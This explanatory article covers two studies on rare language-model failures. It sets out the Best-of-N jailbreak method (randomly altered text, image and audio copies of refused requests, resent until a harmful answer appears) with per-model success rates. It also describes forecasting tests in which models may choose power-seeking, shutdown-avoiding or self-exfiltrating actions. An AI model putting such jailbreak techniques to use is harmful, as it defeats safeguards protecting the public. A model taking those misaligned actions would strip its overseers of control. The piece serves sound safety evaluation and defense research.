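# Best-of-N Jailbreaking and Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors: Two Anthropic Studies of Failures That Appear Only at Scale

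## Why a model can pass its tests and still fail in use

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Before releasing one, a developer tests it for dangerous behavior, for instance by asking for help with a chemical weapon and checking that the model refuses. These tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, but after release the model may answer billions a day. At that volume, a failure too rare to appear in the tests can happen often.

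Two linked papers study that gap. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took requests that leading models normally refuse and sent each one up to 10,000 times with random changes to its form. Most of the requests eventually got a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict how bad the failures would be among tens of thousands of queries. The explanation for both results starts with how a model produces text.

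### Responses as random draws

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and for Claude it is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares this to throwing a dart at a line divided into segments, one for each token. Each segment is as long as its token's probability, so a token with probability 0.45 is hit 45% of the time. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next one.

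These draws compound over a whole answer. If the most likely token had probability 0.45 at each of ten steps, the model would write the ten most likely tokens in a row only about once in 2,900 answers. The same query sent twice therefore tends to produce two different answers, though they usually differ in little more than wording. But the model conditions each token on everything before it, so one unlikely token near the start can change the rest of the answer substantially, for example from a refusal to an explanation.

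Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. The model gives each token a score z, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1, tokens are drawn using the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens, until near zero the top token has almost all of it. At any temperature above zero, every token has some chance of being picked. But deployed systems often also discard the least likely tokens before drawing, so a model won't necessarily produce every possible text, even if it is sampled indefinitely. How often harmful text can still appear after this step has to be measured.

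Setting the temperature to zero does not make a commercial model fully predictable either. Hughes and colleagues still got varying outputs at that setting, which they attributed to rounding in the arithmetic and to computation being spread over many machines. Some products are also dropping the setting. Real Python, a site for programmers, reports that Anthropic's programming interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

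Developers use safeguards to prevent harmful outputs. One is training the model to decline requests for dangerous help. Another is a classifier, a separate program that screens for dangerous content. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs one classifier for biology and another for cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. A jailbreak is an input designed to get around such safeguards.

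Because a model's responses are random, a safeguard can hold on one attempt at a query and fail on the next. Jones and colleagues call the chance that one response to a fixed query shows a given behavior the query's *elicitation probability*. A tester can estimate it by sending the same query many times and counting how often the behavior appears. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) drew 100 samples for each combination of model, prompt and temperature, and found failure probabilities above zero for every model tested. A test that draws a single response per query misses most of these failures, since a query with an elicitation probability of 1% passes 99 times out of 100.

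Published safety results do not always distinguish the share of queries that fail from the share of responses that fail. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an earlier model. According to the report, 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and for one of the four prompts only about half of the responses failed. So 4 in 328 is the share of prompts that failed at least once. Users receive individual responses, but readers cannot calculate the share of those that failed from the published figures.

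### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time it answers. It gets through one answer safely with probability 1 − p, through two independent answers with probability (1 − p)², and through n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Take a failure with a probability of one in a million.

| Queries answered | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures |
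|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 10 |
| 1 billion | practically 100% | 1,000 |

A developer who runs 1,000 test queries has one chance in a thousand of seeing this failure, but is almost certain to see it after release. The probability in the middle row is 63% rather than 100% because a million queries produce one failure only on average. Some batches of a million contain two or three, and about 37% contain none.

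The last column is n times p, the formula that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses to turn a measured failure rate into a number of incidents. When p is small, the chance of at least one failure is close to 1 − e^(−np), so it also depends almost entirely on that product. A model that fails one-tenth as often per answer as its predecessor, but is used ten times as much, is therefore about as likely to fail at least once.

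In real use, p varies from query to query. It may be practically zero for a question about cooking and 30% for a well-made jailbreak. For n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each answered once, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. The simple formula still holds if the queries are drawn independently from one large population, with p now being the average elicitation probability in that population.

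The same reasoning applies to an attacker who keeps making one request. The altered copies of the request have different elicitation probabilities, but if the attacker picks the alterations independently at random, p is again the average of those probabilities. If a request succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average, a tester who tries it ten times will almost certainly see it fail every time, so the model will look safe, but an attacker who tries it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer.

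### What a clean test rules out

A tester has to do this calculation in reverse, using a test with no failures to work out how large the unknown p could still be. Testers usually find the value of p that would give a clean result only 5% of the time, by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n.

If a language model produces no failures in 1,000 independent test queries, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence, or about 3,000 failures per million queries. Statisticians call this calculation, 3 divided by the number of trials, the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without a death or complication, and described it as a good approximation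 for more than 30 cases.

The figure is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true rate may be far lower, or zero. Drug-safety specialists apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make an unobserved effect look more frequent than it is. A clean test is consistent with a model that never fails and also with one that fails 2,000 times in a million queries.

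Kaur applies this reasoning to the test sets that AI developers use. AdvBench, a widely cited collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a perfect score on it allows a failure rate of up to 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 answers has a 59% chance of getting through all 520 prompts without a failure, and a model that fails once in 10,000 has a 95% chance. Quadrupling the test to 2,100 prompts lowers those figures to 12% and 81%. Such tests are still useful for more common failures. If a model fails once in 100 answers, 299 prompts are enough to bring its chance of passing below 5%, whereas a failure rate of one in a million requires about three million prompts to meet the same standard. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which deals with AI systems that act over many steps, notes that the literature had already described the difficulty of proving very small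 failure probabilities by testing in 1993.

Even these estimates are a little optimistic, because they assume independent queries. Test authors often write prompts in families, from a common template, and a model that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the others. Using a standard correction given by Kaur, 1,000 prompts in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, carry about as much information as 290 independent ones. This would raise the ceiling on the failure rate from 3 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 100. The rule also covers only the kinds of queries tested. If users send other kinds, a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate without a further assumption about how the two sets of queries are related.

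A developer therefore cannot predict failures across a billion queries by counting failures in a thousand. Counting also hides differences between queries. Two queries that each draw a refusal are counted the same, even if one's elicitation probability is 20% and the other's is one in a billion. Measuring those probabilities shows how likely each query is to produce a failure, even when none has occurred.

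### Two questions, two papers

The two papers use this arithmetic to answer different questions. Hughes and colleagues ask how often an attacker who can make N attempts at a given request will succeed. They measure this with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test set for which at least one of the N attempts produces a harmful response.

Jones and colleagues study how bad the worst query will be as the number of distinct queries grows. Their main measure is the worst-query risk, the largest elicitation probability among n queries. This risk can arise without anyone attacking the model. For example, some of their experiments concern a model that might choose power-seeking actions while working in a role such as business assistant.

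A hypothetical example shows why the worst query should be measured separately from the aggregate risk. If a million queries each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure across them is 63%. No single query is dangerous, though, and a user who repeats one a hundred times will almost certainly not see a failure. If instead one query has an elicitation probability of 63% and the rest are safe, the aggregate risk is the same, but anyone who finds the bad query can reuse it and cause a failure about two times in three. A developer could also find and fix that one query, but not a million queries that each carry a tiny risk.

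The two papers also have somewhat different origins. John Hughes of Speechmatics, a speech-recognition company, led the Best-of-N Jailbreaking study jointly with Sara Price and Aengus Lynch. All three were affiliated with MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, and Lynch was also affiliated with University College London (UCL). Three of their co-authors were at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude: Erik Jones, who helped with the statistical analysis, and Ethan Perez and Mrinank Sharma, who supervised the project in turn. Anthropic supplied computing credits and funding for the three leaders. The paper appeared in December 2024, and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published it in its main track in 2025. The NeurIPS version lists an eleventh author, Arushi Somani.

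Anthropic had a much larger role in the forecasting study, which followed in February 2025. Eight of its ten authors were at Anthropic, including the lead authors, Jones and Meg Tong, and again Perez and Sharma. The other two were Mohammed Mahfoud of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and William Fithian of the University of California, Berkeley. They forecast failures only in Anthropic's own models. In its announcement, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic describes the work as part of a major goal of its alignment research, which is to predict dangerous behavior in AI models before it occurs.

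## The experiment: repeating a refused request in thousands of random variations

Hughes and colleagues took 159 direct requests from HarmBench, a public collection for testing whether models refuse to help with harmful tasks. They left out requests that concern copyright or need accompanying material. For each request, a program made a randomly altered copy, sent it to a model and collected one response.

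The alterations, called augmentations, change the form of a request but leave its meaning recognizable. In text, the program changed capitalization, the order of letters and individual characters. For models that accept images, it displayed the request as text in an image and varied the font, size, color, position and background. For models that accept speech, it varied the speed, pitch, volume and background sound of recordings of the requests read aloud. The program generated each copy at random, without using the results of earlier attempts.

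A second model, GPT-4o, graded every response. If it judged a response harmful, the program moved on to the next request. Otherwise the program kept trying, up to 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. Hughes and colleagues then read every flagged response and reclassified the false alarms as failed attempts.

The result of a single run depends on luck, since a request that succeeded at attempt 900 might have succeeded at attempt 40 with a different sequence of variations. Repeating every run many times would have taken much more computation, so the researchers used bootstrapping, which simulates new runs from recorded data. They redrew each request's recorded attempts in random order 100 times. The published success rate for a given N is the average over those 100 simulated runs.

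### Results on 2024 models

When given each of the 159 requests once in plain text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one (0.6%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none. When the requests were repeated with random alterations, every model gave harmful answers to more of them.

| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
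| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

All of these are 2024 models, and their developers have since released several generations of successors. More than half of the successful jailbreaks of the Claude and GPT models came within the first 100 attempts, compared with 22% to 30% for the Gemini models. The full run of text attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $1,350, including the grader.

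Hughes and colleagues also attacked a small open model, Llama 3 8B, defended with circuit breakers. This defense trains a model to produce nonsense instead of a usable answer when its internal states are associated with harmful content. The attack succeeded on 52% of requests, compared with 94% for Llama 3.1 8B without the defense. Against Cygnet, a commercial system from Gray Swan that combines circuit breakers with undisclosed defenses, the attack at first succeeded on only 5%. The rate rose to 67% after the researchers adapted the instructions that accompanied each request. In 90% of the responses that the grader flagged, Cygnet stopped partway through, after some harmful information had already appeared.

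Images worked less well than text. GPT-4o failed on 56% of requests after 7,200 image attempts, compared with 87% after the same number of text attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 33% with images. With speech, Gemini 1.5 Pro failed on 59%, and the version of GPT-4o behind ChatGPT's voice mode failed on 71%.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

The success rates in the table rise more slowly as N increases, and Hughes and colleagues fitted a simple formula to this pattern:

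−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

ASR is the attack success rate, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each model. The left side is zero when every request has succeeded and grows as the success rate falls. The right side is a power law, so plotting the left side against the number of attempts on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. The constant a sets the line's height, and b how steeply it falls. This pattern can occur when some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others.

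Two published figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are enough for a rough estimate of a and b. The success rate was 41% at N = 100 and 78% at N = 10,000. Using natural logarithms, −log(ASR) fell from 0.89 to 0.25, a factor of about 3.6, while N rose by a factor of 100. Solving 100^b = 3.6 gives b ≈ 0.28, and a is then about 3.2.

This estimate uses only two points, whereas the paper fits the whole curve. It gives a success rate of about 62% at N = 1,000, close to the 62.7% that Hughes and colleagues measured, but this match is fairly easy to get because 1,000 lies between the two points. It also gives 88% at N = 100,000, which is outside that range and which nobody tested. Each tenfold increase in attempts cuts −log(ASR) nearly in half, and at high success rates that quantity is close to the share of requests not yet jailbroken. Jailbreaking the last few requests therefore takes many more attempts.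 By the same estimate, a 95% success rate would take about 3 million attempts per request.

In a harder test, Hughes and colleagues fitted the formula to only the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate at the end of the full run, which for text was ten times as long. The predictions were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio). For the most vulnerable models, the formula consistently underestimated the success rate.

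Part of the reason was the bootstrapping, which assumed that a request that had failed in all 1,000 attempts would never succeed, although many such requests later did. Giving these requests small nonzero probabilities instead reduced the error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on text from 3.3 points to 0.9, and for GPT-4o from 5.0 to 3.3. But with images it made the forecasts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro too high by 32 and 26 points. The right correction depends on how hard it is to get the remaining requests to succeed, and a short run provides almost no information about that.

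The forecast is fairly accurate for up to ten times as many attempts, given the same requests and the same kind of attack. It does not extend to new requests, a problem that Jones and colleagues took up.

### Why random changes help

Resending the same text does not change its elicitation probability, so it will not help if that probability is practically zero. An altered copy may have a much higher probability. Best-of-N therefore searches over queries as well as responses.

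The experiments support this explanation. With 500 attempts per request, altered text succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as unaltered text, depending on the model. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, the success rate was 24% with altered text and about 7% with unaltered text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave a harmful answer when a request shown as an image was repeated 500 times without changes.

The altered copies still worked at temperature 0, where a model's responses to the same input hardly vary. Compared with temperature 1, their success rate on text dropped by 0.7 points for Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the other models in between. Resending the unaltered text at temperature 0 gained almost nothing on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. A developer can't remove the problem by making the model's output deterministic, because the attacker supplies randomness through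 the input.

Hughes and colleagues looked for features that distinguished the successful copies and found none. They saw no significant link between the kind of alteration and the content of the request. They also showed models lists of successful and unsuccessful copies, and the models could not describe a difference between the two groups.

Copies that had worked once often failed when sent again. When the researchers resent successful copies 100 times each at temperature 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer 46% of the time, GPT-4o 24% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 15%. The average over six models was about 29%. At temperature 0 the average was only slightly higher, about 33%, but individual copies tended to work either nearly always or nearly never.

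Even 29% is far above the rate for a typical copy. In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) repeated the text experiment on Llama 3 8B with 5,000 altered copies of each request. Their automated grader classified the responses to 3.4% of the 795,000 copies as harmful. The two figures are only loosely comparable because the models differ, but they fit the idea that the attack finds unusually weak spots by chance.

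Requests that took more attempts on one model tended to take more on others. When Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by number of attempts, the rankings for most pairs of models had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean the same order. The model with circuit breakers was an exception, at 0.3 to 0.5, which suggests that this defense protects against a somewhat different set of requests. The number of attempts was much less stable than the rankings, and for a single request it often varied by several orders of magnitude between runs.

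Hughes and colleagues found that combining random variation with other known jailbreaks raised success rates further and reduced the number of attempts needed.

### How far to trust the percentages

A response counted as a success if it contained information relevant to the harmful request, even if it was incomplete. Hughes and colleagues say that most successes were comprehensive and argue that fragments can also be misused. Still, the share of requests that drew complete and accurate instructions was probably smaller than the 78% that drew some harmful information.

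Errors by the grader, by contrast, mostly made the measured success rate too low. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 10,000 attempts. In this experiment, a false alarm ended the run for that request, and the human reviewers then counted the request as unbroken, even though more attempts might have broken it. Hughes and colleagues say this is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 level off at high N. The reviewers also read only flagged responses, so they could not catch harmful ones that the grader had missed.

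Human review matters in this kind of study. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, ran up to 10,000 attempts per request on small open models and compared two automated graders. In a blind check of 500 responses from one model, a human reviewer agreed with only 14% of Granite Guardian's "harmful" verdicts, but with 79% of those from HarmBench's classifier. Two studies with different graders can therefore report very different success rates for the same model.

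The published error bars show how much the result varies with the order of the attempts, but they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of requests. If the 159 requests are treated as a sample from a larger set of similar ones, the 78% success rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The rate could differ by more for other kinds of requests, such as the highly technical questions that matter most for biological weapons.

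The researchers also accessed the commercial models through APIs and turned off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. The Gemini results therefore exclude any protection from that filter. For any model, a success rate at N = 10,000 assumes that the provider allows all 10,000 attempts. A company could reduce N by limiting or suspending accounts after repeated suspicious requests, even if its model were no better at refusing.

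### Defenses and newer models

A defense can lower the whole curve, make it rise more slowly, or both. Armstrong and colleagues tested a filter that lowers the whole curve. Before a prompt reaches the main model, a separate model checks several times whether it is dangerous or looks like a jailbreak, and the system blocks it if enough of the checks flag it. The filter blocked all 1,045 successful prompts that Hughes and colleagues had published. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, it also blocked 99.8% of 1,000 successful prompts from the replication and wrongly blocked one of 250 ordinary prompts.

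Armstrong and colleagues expect such a filter to make the attack about 500 times harder without changing the exponent b. On the two-point sketch for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10,000 attempts would then succeed only as often as 20 do without the filter, and the success rate would fall from 78% to about 25%. An attacker would need 500 times as many attempts to get back to 78%. This assumes that the filter misses the same share of successful copies for every request. It may do better than that, because a copy garbled enough to confuse the filter may also confuse the model. It may do worse if it has blind spots for particular requests. We can't tell from the test, because the attackers who produced those prompts were not trying to get past a filter.

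Another approach is to change the model itself. Models often depend on a single internal feature to refuse, and a jailbreak that suppresses it can disable refusal. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, repeatedly switched off the features a model was using to refuse and trained it to refuse without them, so that it developed several independent refusal features. Across five models and six other kinds of jailbreak, this cut success rates by 90% to 97%. Those attacks use optimized or hand-written prompts instead of random variation, so the figures are only indirect evidence about Best-of-N.

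There is little public evidence on current commercial models. The NeurIPS version of the paper adds reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In its abstract, Hughes and colleagues describe the attack as similarly effective against models like OpenAI's o1, which dates from 2024. No one appears to have published a curve of the attack's success rate up to 10,000 attempts for a 2026 model protected by its full set of classifiers. One obstacle is that the terms of service of commercial models forbid this kind of experiment, which is partly why Biroli tested only open models.

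In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested classifiers that screen both the user's input and the model's output against other attacks. On a random sample of prompts from people hired or invited to break the system, the classifiers cut the success rate from about 14% to 0.5%. This average doesn't show how often repeated attempts would succeed. It could mean that 0.5% of prompts always work and the rest never do, in which case repeating a failed prompt is useless, or that every prompt works 0.5% of the time, in which case a thousand repeats will almost certainly produce a success. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a more robust successor that needs less computation, reports the number of serious vulnerabilities found per thousand queries, which doesn't distinguish between these cases either.

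In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the dangerous requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026 they found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The last two are much better protected against these attacks. But an attacker using Best-of-N needs only one success on one request, so a method that works 1% of the time could be enough, even though it falls far short of the 75% threshold.

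Two other 2026 studies tested defenses against variants of Best-of-N, with less encouraging results. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, a filter on spoken input did little to protect one model. Two versions of the attack succeeded 59% and 34% of the time without the filter, and 61% and 31% with it, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 12% to 25%. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* describes a filter with a statistical guarantee about its risk. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who keeps sending new versions of the same request, so the researchers measured that case separately and presented the result as a diagnostic only.

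## The experiment: predicting rare failures from a small test set

Jones and colleagues' forecasts, unlike Hughes and colleagues' curve, are about untested queries. Jones and colleagues assume that these queries come from the same source as the tested ones and differ only in number.

### Fitting a line to the worst queries

Jones and colleagues call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method. It has four steps:

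1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of the m test queries.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the log of the share of queries above it.
4. Extend the line to smaller shares, and convert the scores it gives back into probabilities.

The conversion keeps the queries in the same order. A probability of one in a million becomes a score of −2.6, one in 10,000 becomes −2.2, and 50% becomes 0.4. Every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so the line can never forecast a risk above 100%. With 1,000 test queries, the fit uses only the ten highest scores. The highest marks roughly the top 0.1% of queries, and the tenth-highest marks roughly the top 1%.

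The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximums of many large samples follow one of three types of distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual values. In the upper tail of one of these types, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above a given level shrinks exponentially as the level rises, so the log of that share falls in a straight line.

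The theory does not show that elicitation scores are of the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues argue that they are, by analogy with language model training, where the log of prediction error falls steadily with the log of computing power. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst one is a crude search for failures, so they expected it to follow a similar trend. Even if the scores are of the Gumbel type, the line may not be straight. Maxima drawn from a normal distribution also approach the Gumbel, but *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that the log of a normal tail is curved. The method therefore works only if the line stays straight out to the size of the deployment, which has to be checked against data.

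### From the line to a power law

Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. If the fitted line has slope a and intercept b, then equation 4 of the paper is:

log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

The slope is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Since log(1/n) equals −log n, solving for the score gives:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The paper's equation 5 has log n − b here, which is a sign error. To get back to probabilities, let pₙ be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Its score is −log(−log pₙ), so −log pₙ equals e^(−Q(n)), and substituting Q(n) gives:

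−log pₙ = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Because a is negative, −log pₙ falls as a fixed power of n. Hughes and colleagues' curve has the same form, with the attack success rate in place of the worst query's elicitation probability.

The risk can grow quickly as the number of queries increases. Suppose that, in a test, the top 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the top 1-in-1,000 query has one of one in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ p drops from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two-thirds.

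| Query | −log₁₀ p | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 6 | 0.000001 | Measured |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 1 million | 1.19 | 0.065 | Forecast |

A tester who drew one response to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failures. Yet the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will fail about once in 60 tries. The sign error in equation 5 is probably a misprint that did not affect the results, because it would be hard to miss in practice. With the equation as printed, the same line would give the top 1-in-100 query a 99% chance of failure instead of one in a million.

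### Three measures of risk

The worst-query risk comes straight from the line: the forecast is pₙ.

The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, so it captures queries that produce the behavior routinely. To forecast it, Jones and colleagues use the line in reverse, finding the n at which pₙ reaches the threshold. In the invented example, about one query in 2.6 million would have an elicitation probability above 10%.

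Jones and colleagues use simulation to estimate the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure across all n queries. They draw n elicitation probabilities at random, using the measured values for ordinary queries and the extended line for queries rarer than one in m, and then combine them.

If the line in the example held throughout, the worst of a million queries would fail only 6.5% of the time, but the chance of at least one failure across all million would be roughly 70%. Most of that risk would come from hundreds of queries that each fail a few percent of the time or less. Jones and colleagues also found high aggregate risk in their data where no single query had a high elicitation probability.

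### Tests on dangerous information

For the main test, Jones and colleagues wrote 19 questions about hazardous chemical and biological substances. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training to generate 100,000 queries per question to draw out the answer. They discarded any query that already contained the key word of the answer, since a real attacker would not know it. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

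In most of these tests, the researchers wrote one short harmful answer to each question and, rather than sampling responses, computed the exact probability that the model would produce that answer, which takes a single pass through the model. For the behavior frequency, they used only the probability of the answer's key word, given the words before it, because whole sentences were too improbable to cross any useful threshold.

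They then divided the queries into small test sets and much larger deployment sets, made a forecast from each test set and compared it with the measured result. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the test set, which is equivalent to assuming that −log p is log-normal. The table shows the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of 10. The table also includes a second set of tests, on multiple-choice questions.

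| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk (m = 1,000) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Multiple choice: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Multiple choice: behavior frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

For worst-query risk, an average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50, compared with 250 for the baseline, although 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

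Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the average error by about 0.7, whereas the baseline hardly improved. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. The baseline would be expected to forecast too low if the true tail is close to a straight line, because a normal distribution thins out faster than that.

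The gap between the Gumbel-tail and baseline forecasts was widest for behavior frequency. The researchers forecast it only when fewer than one in m queries crossed the threshold, so a typical test set contained no such queries. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by a factor of about 6, and the baseline forecasts by a factor of several thousand. Averaging forecasts from many random test sets reduced the Gumbel-tail error from 0.8 to 0.4. Much of the error therefore came from which queries happened to be in the test set, and a developer with only one test set cannot reduce this error by averaging.

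### Tests on power-seeking and red-teaming

The multiple-choice tests involved no attacker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for jobs in fields such as sales and medicine. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a business gives a model to define its role. Claude also wrote 107 questions, each offering one acceptable action and one misaligned action. The misaligned actions involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown (self-preservation), or copying the model's weights or other important information elsewhere (self-exfiltration). A "query" in this test is a system prompt, and its elicitation probability is the chance that the model picks the misaligned action.

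The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. But many of these cases were easy because a test prompt had already pushed the probability above 50%, so the worst case could at most double. When no test prompt had done so, which is when a developer would need a forecast, the average error was 14 points for the forecasts and 18 for the baseline. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions at a time into a single measure, the two methods were about equally accurate. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to artificial multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

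The researchers also tried using the forecasts to plan automated red-teaming, in which one model writes queries to find failures in another. A tester with a fixed budget can buy many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The researchers assumed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet queries cost 10 to 100 times as much as Claude 3.5 Haiku queries, and forecast which option would find the worse query. Across 223 combinations of costs and sizes, the forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time, but the paper gives no baseline for those cases.

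### Where the forecasts could fail

Each forecast rests on ten data points, and Schwarzer and Niekum calculated how much error this causes. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the method tends to forecast too high. For a deployment 100 times the size of the test set, the average forecast is as high as the worst query one would expect in a deployment 4.6 times as large as the actual one. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were likewise more often too high than too low, and in the red-teaming test the overestimate grew as they extrapolated further. Chance causes larger errors than this bias. With 44 test queries and 891 deployment queries, the typical error is equivalent to misjudging the size of the deployment by a factor of about 25. Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates, so a developer cannot tell an accurate forecast from one that is far off.

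The tests are also limited to deployment sets at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test sets, because measuring the true answer for billions of queries would cost too much. Jones and colleagues say that a forecast for billions would need only slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot. That seems optimistic, because with 1,000 test queries the ten fitted points span one order of magnitude, and a forecast for a billion queries would extend the line by six more.

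A more basic limit is that the forecasts assume test and deployment queries come from the same source. Real attackers adapt their queries to the model's responses, and ordinary users find new uses for the model. Neither happened in these experiments. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage and updating the forecasts after release as new queries arrive. Extrapolation is still necessary even with realistic queries. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which uses deployment-like prompts, also loses precision for very rare behaviors.

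A small test set can mislead even when its queries come from the same source as those in deployment. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind. A test set of 1,000 queries will contain none of them about 90% of the time, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. The line then describes only the other queries, and the forecast may be far too low.

The slope also depends on the source of the queries, so a forecast applies to a model together with a particular source. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, argue that the trend may mostly reflect how harmfulness varies among the prompts in a data set. The red-teaming test supports this. In one example that Jones and colleagues plot, the risk rose faster with queries written by Sonnet than with queries written by Haiku, although both were trying to elicit the same behavior.

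### Measuring harm instead of one fixed answer

Most of the results on dangerous information concern the probability of a single sentence. A model could word the same information in many other ways, which the test would not count. The true risk is therefore higher than the measured risk, and it might not follow the same line.

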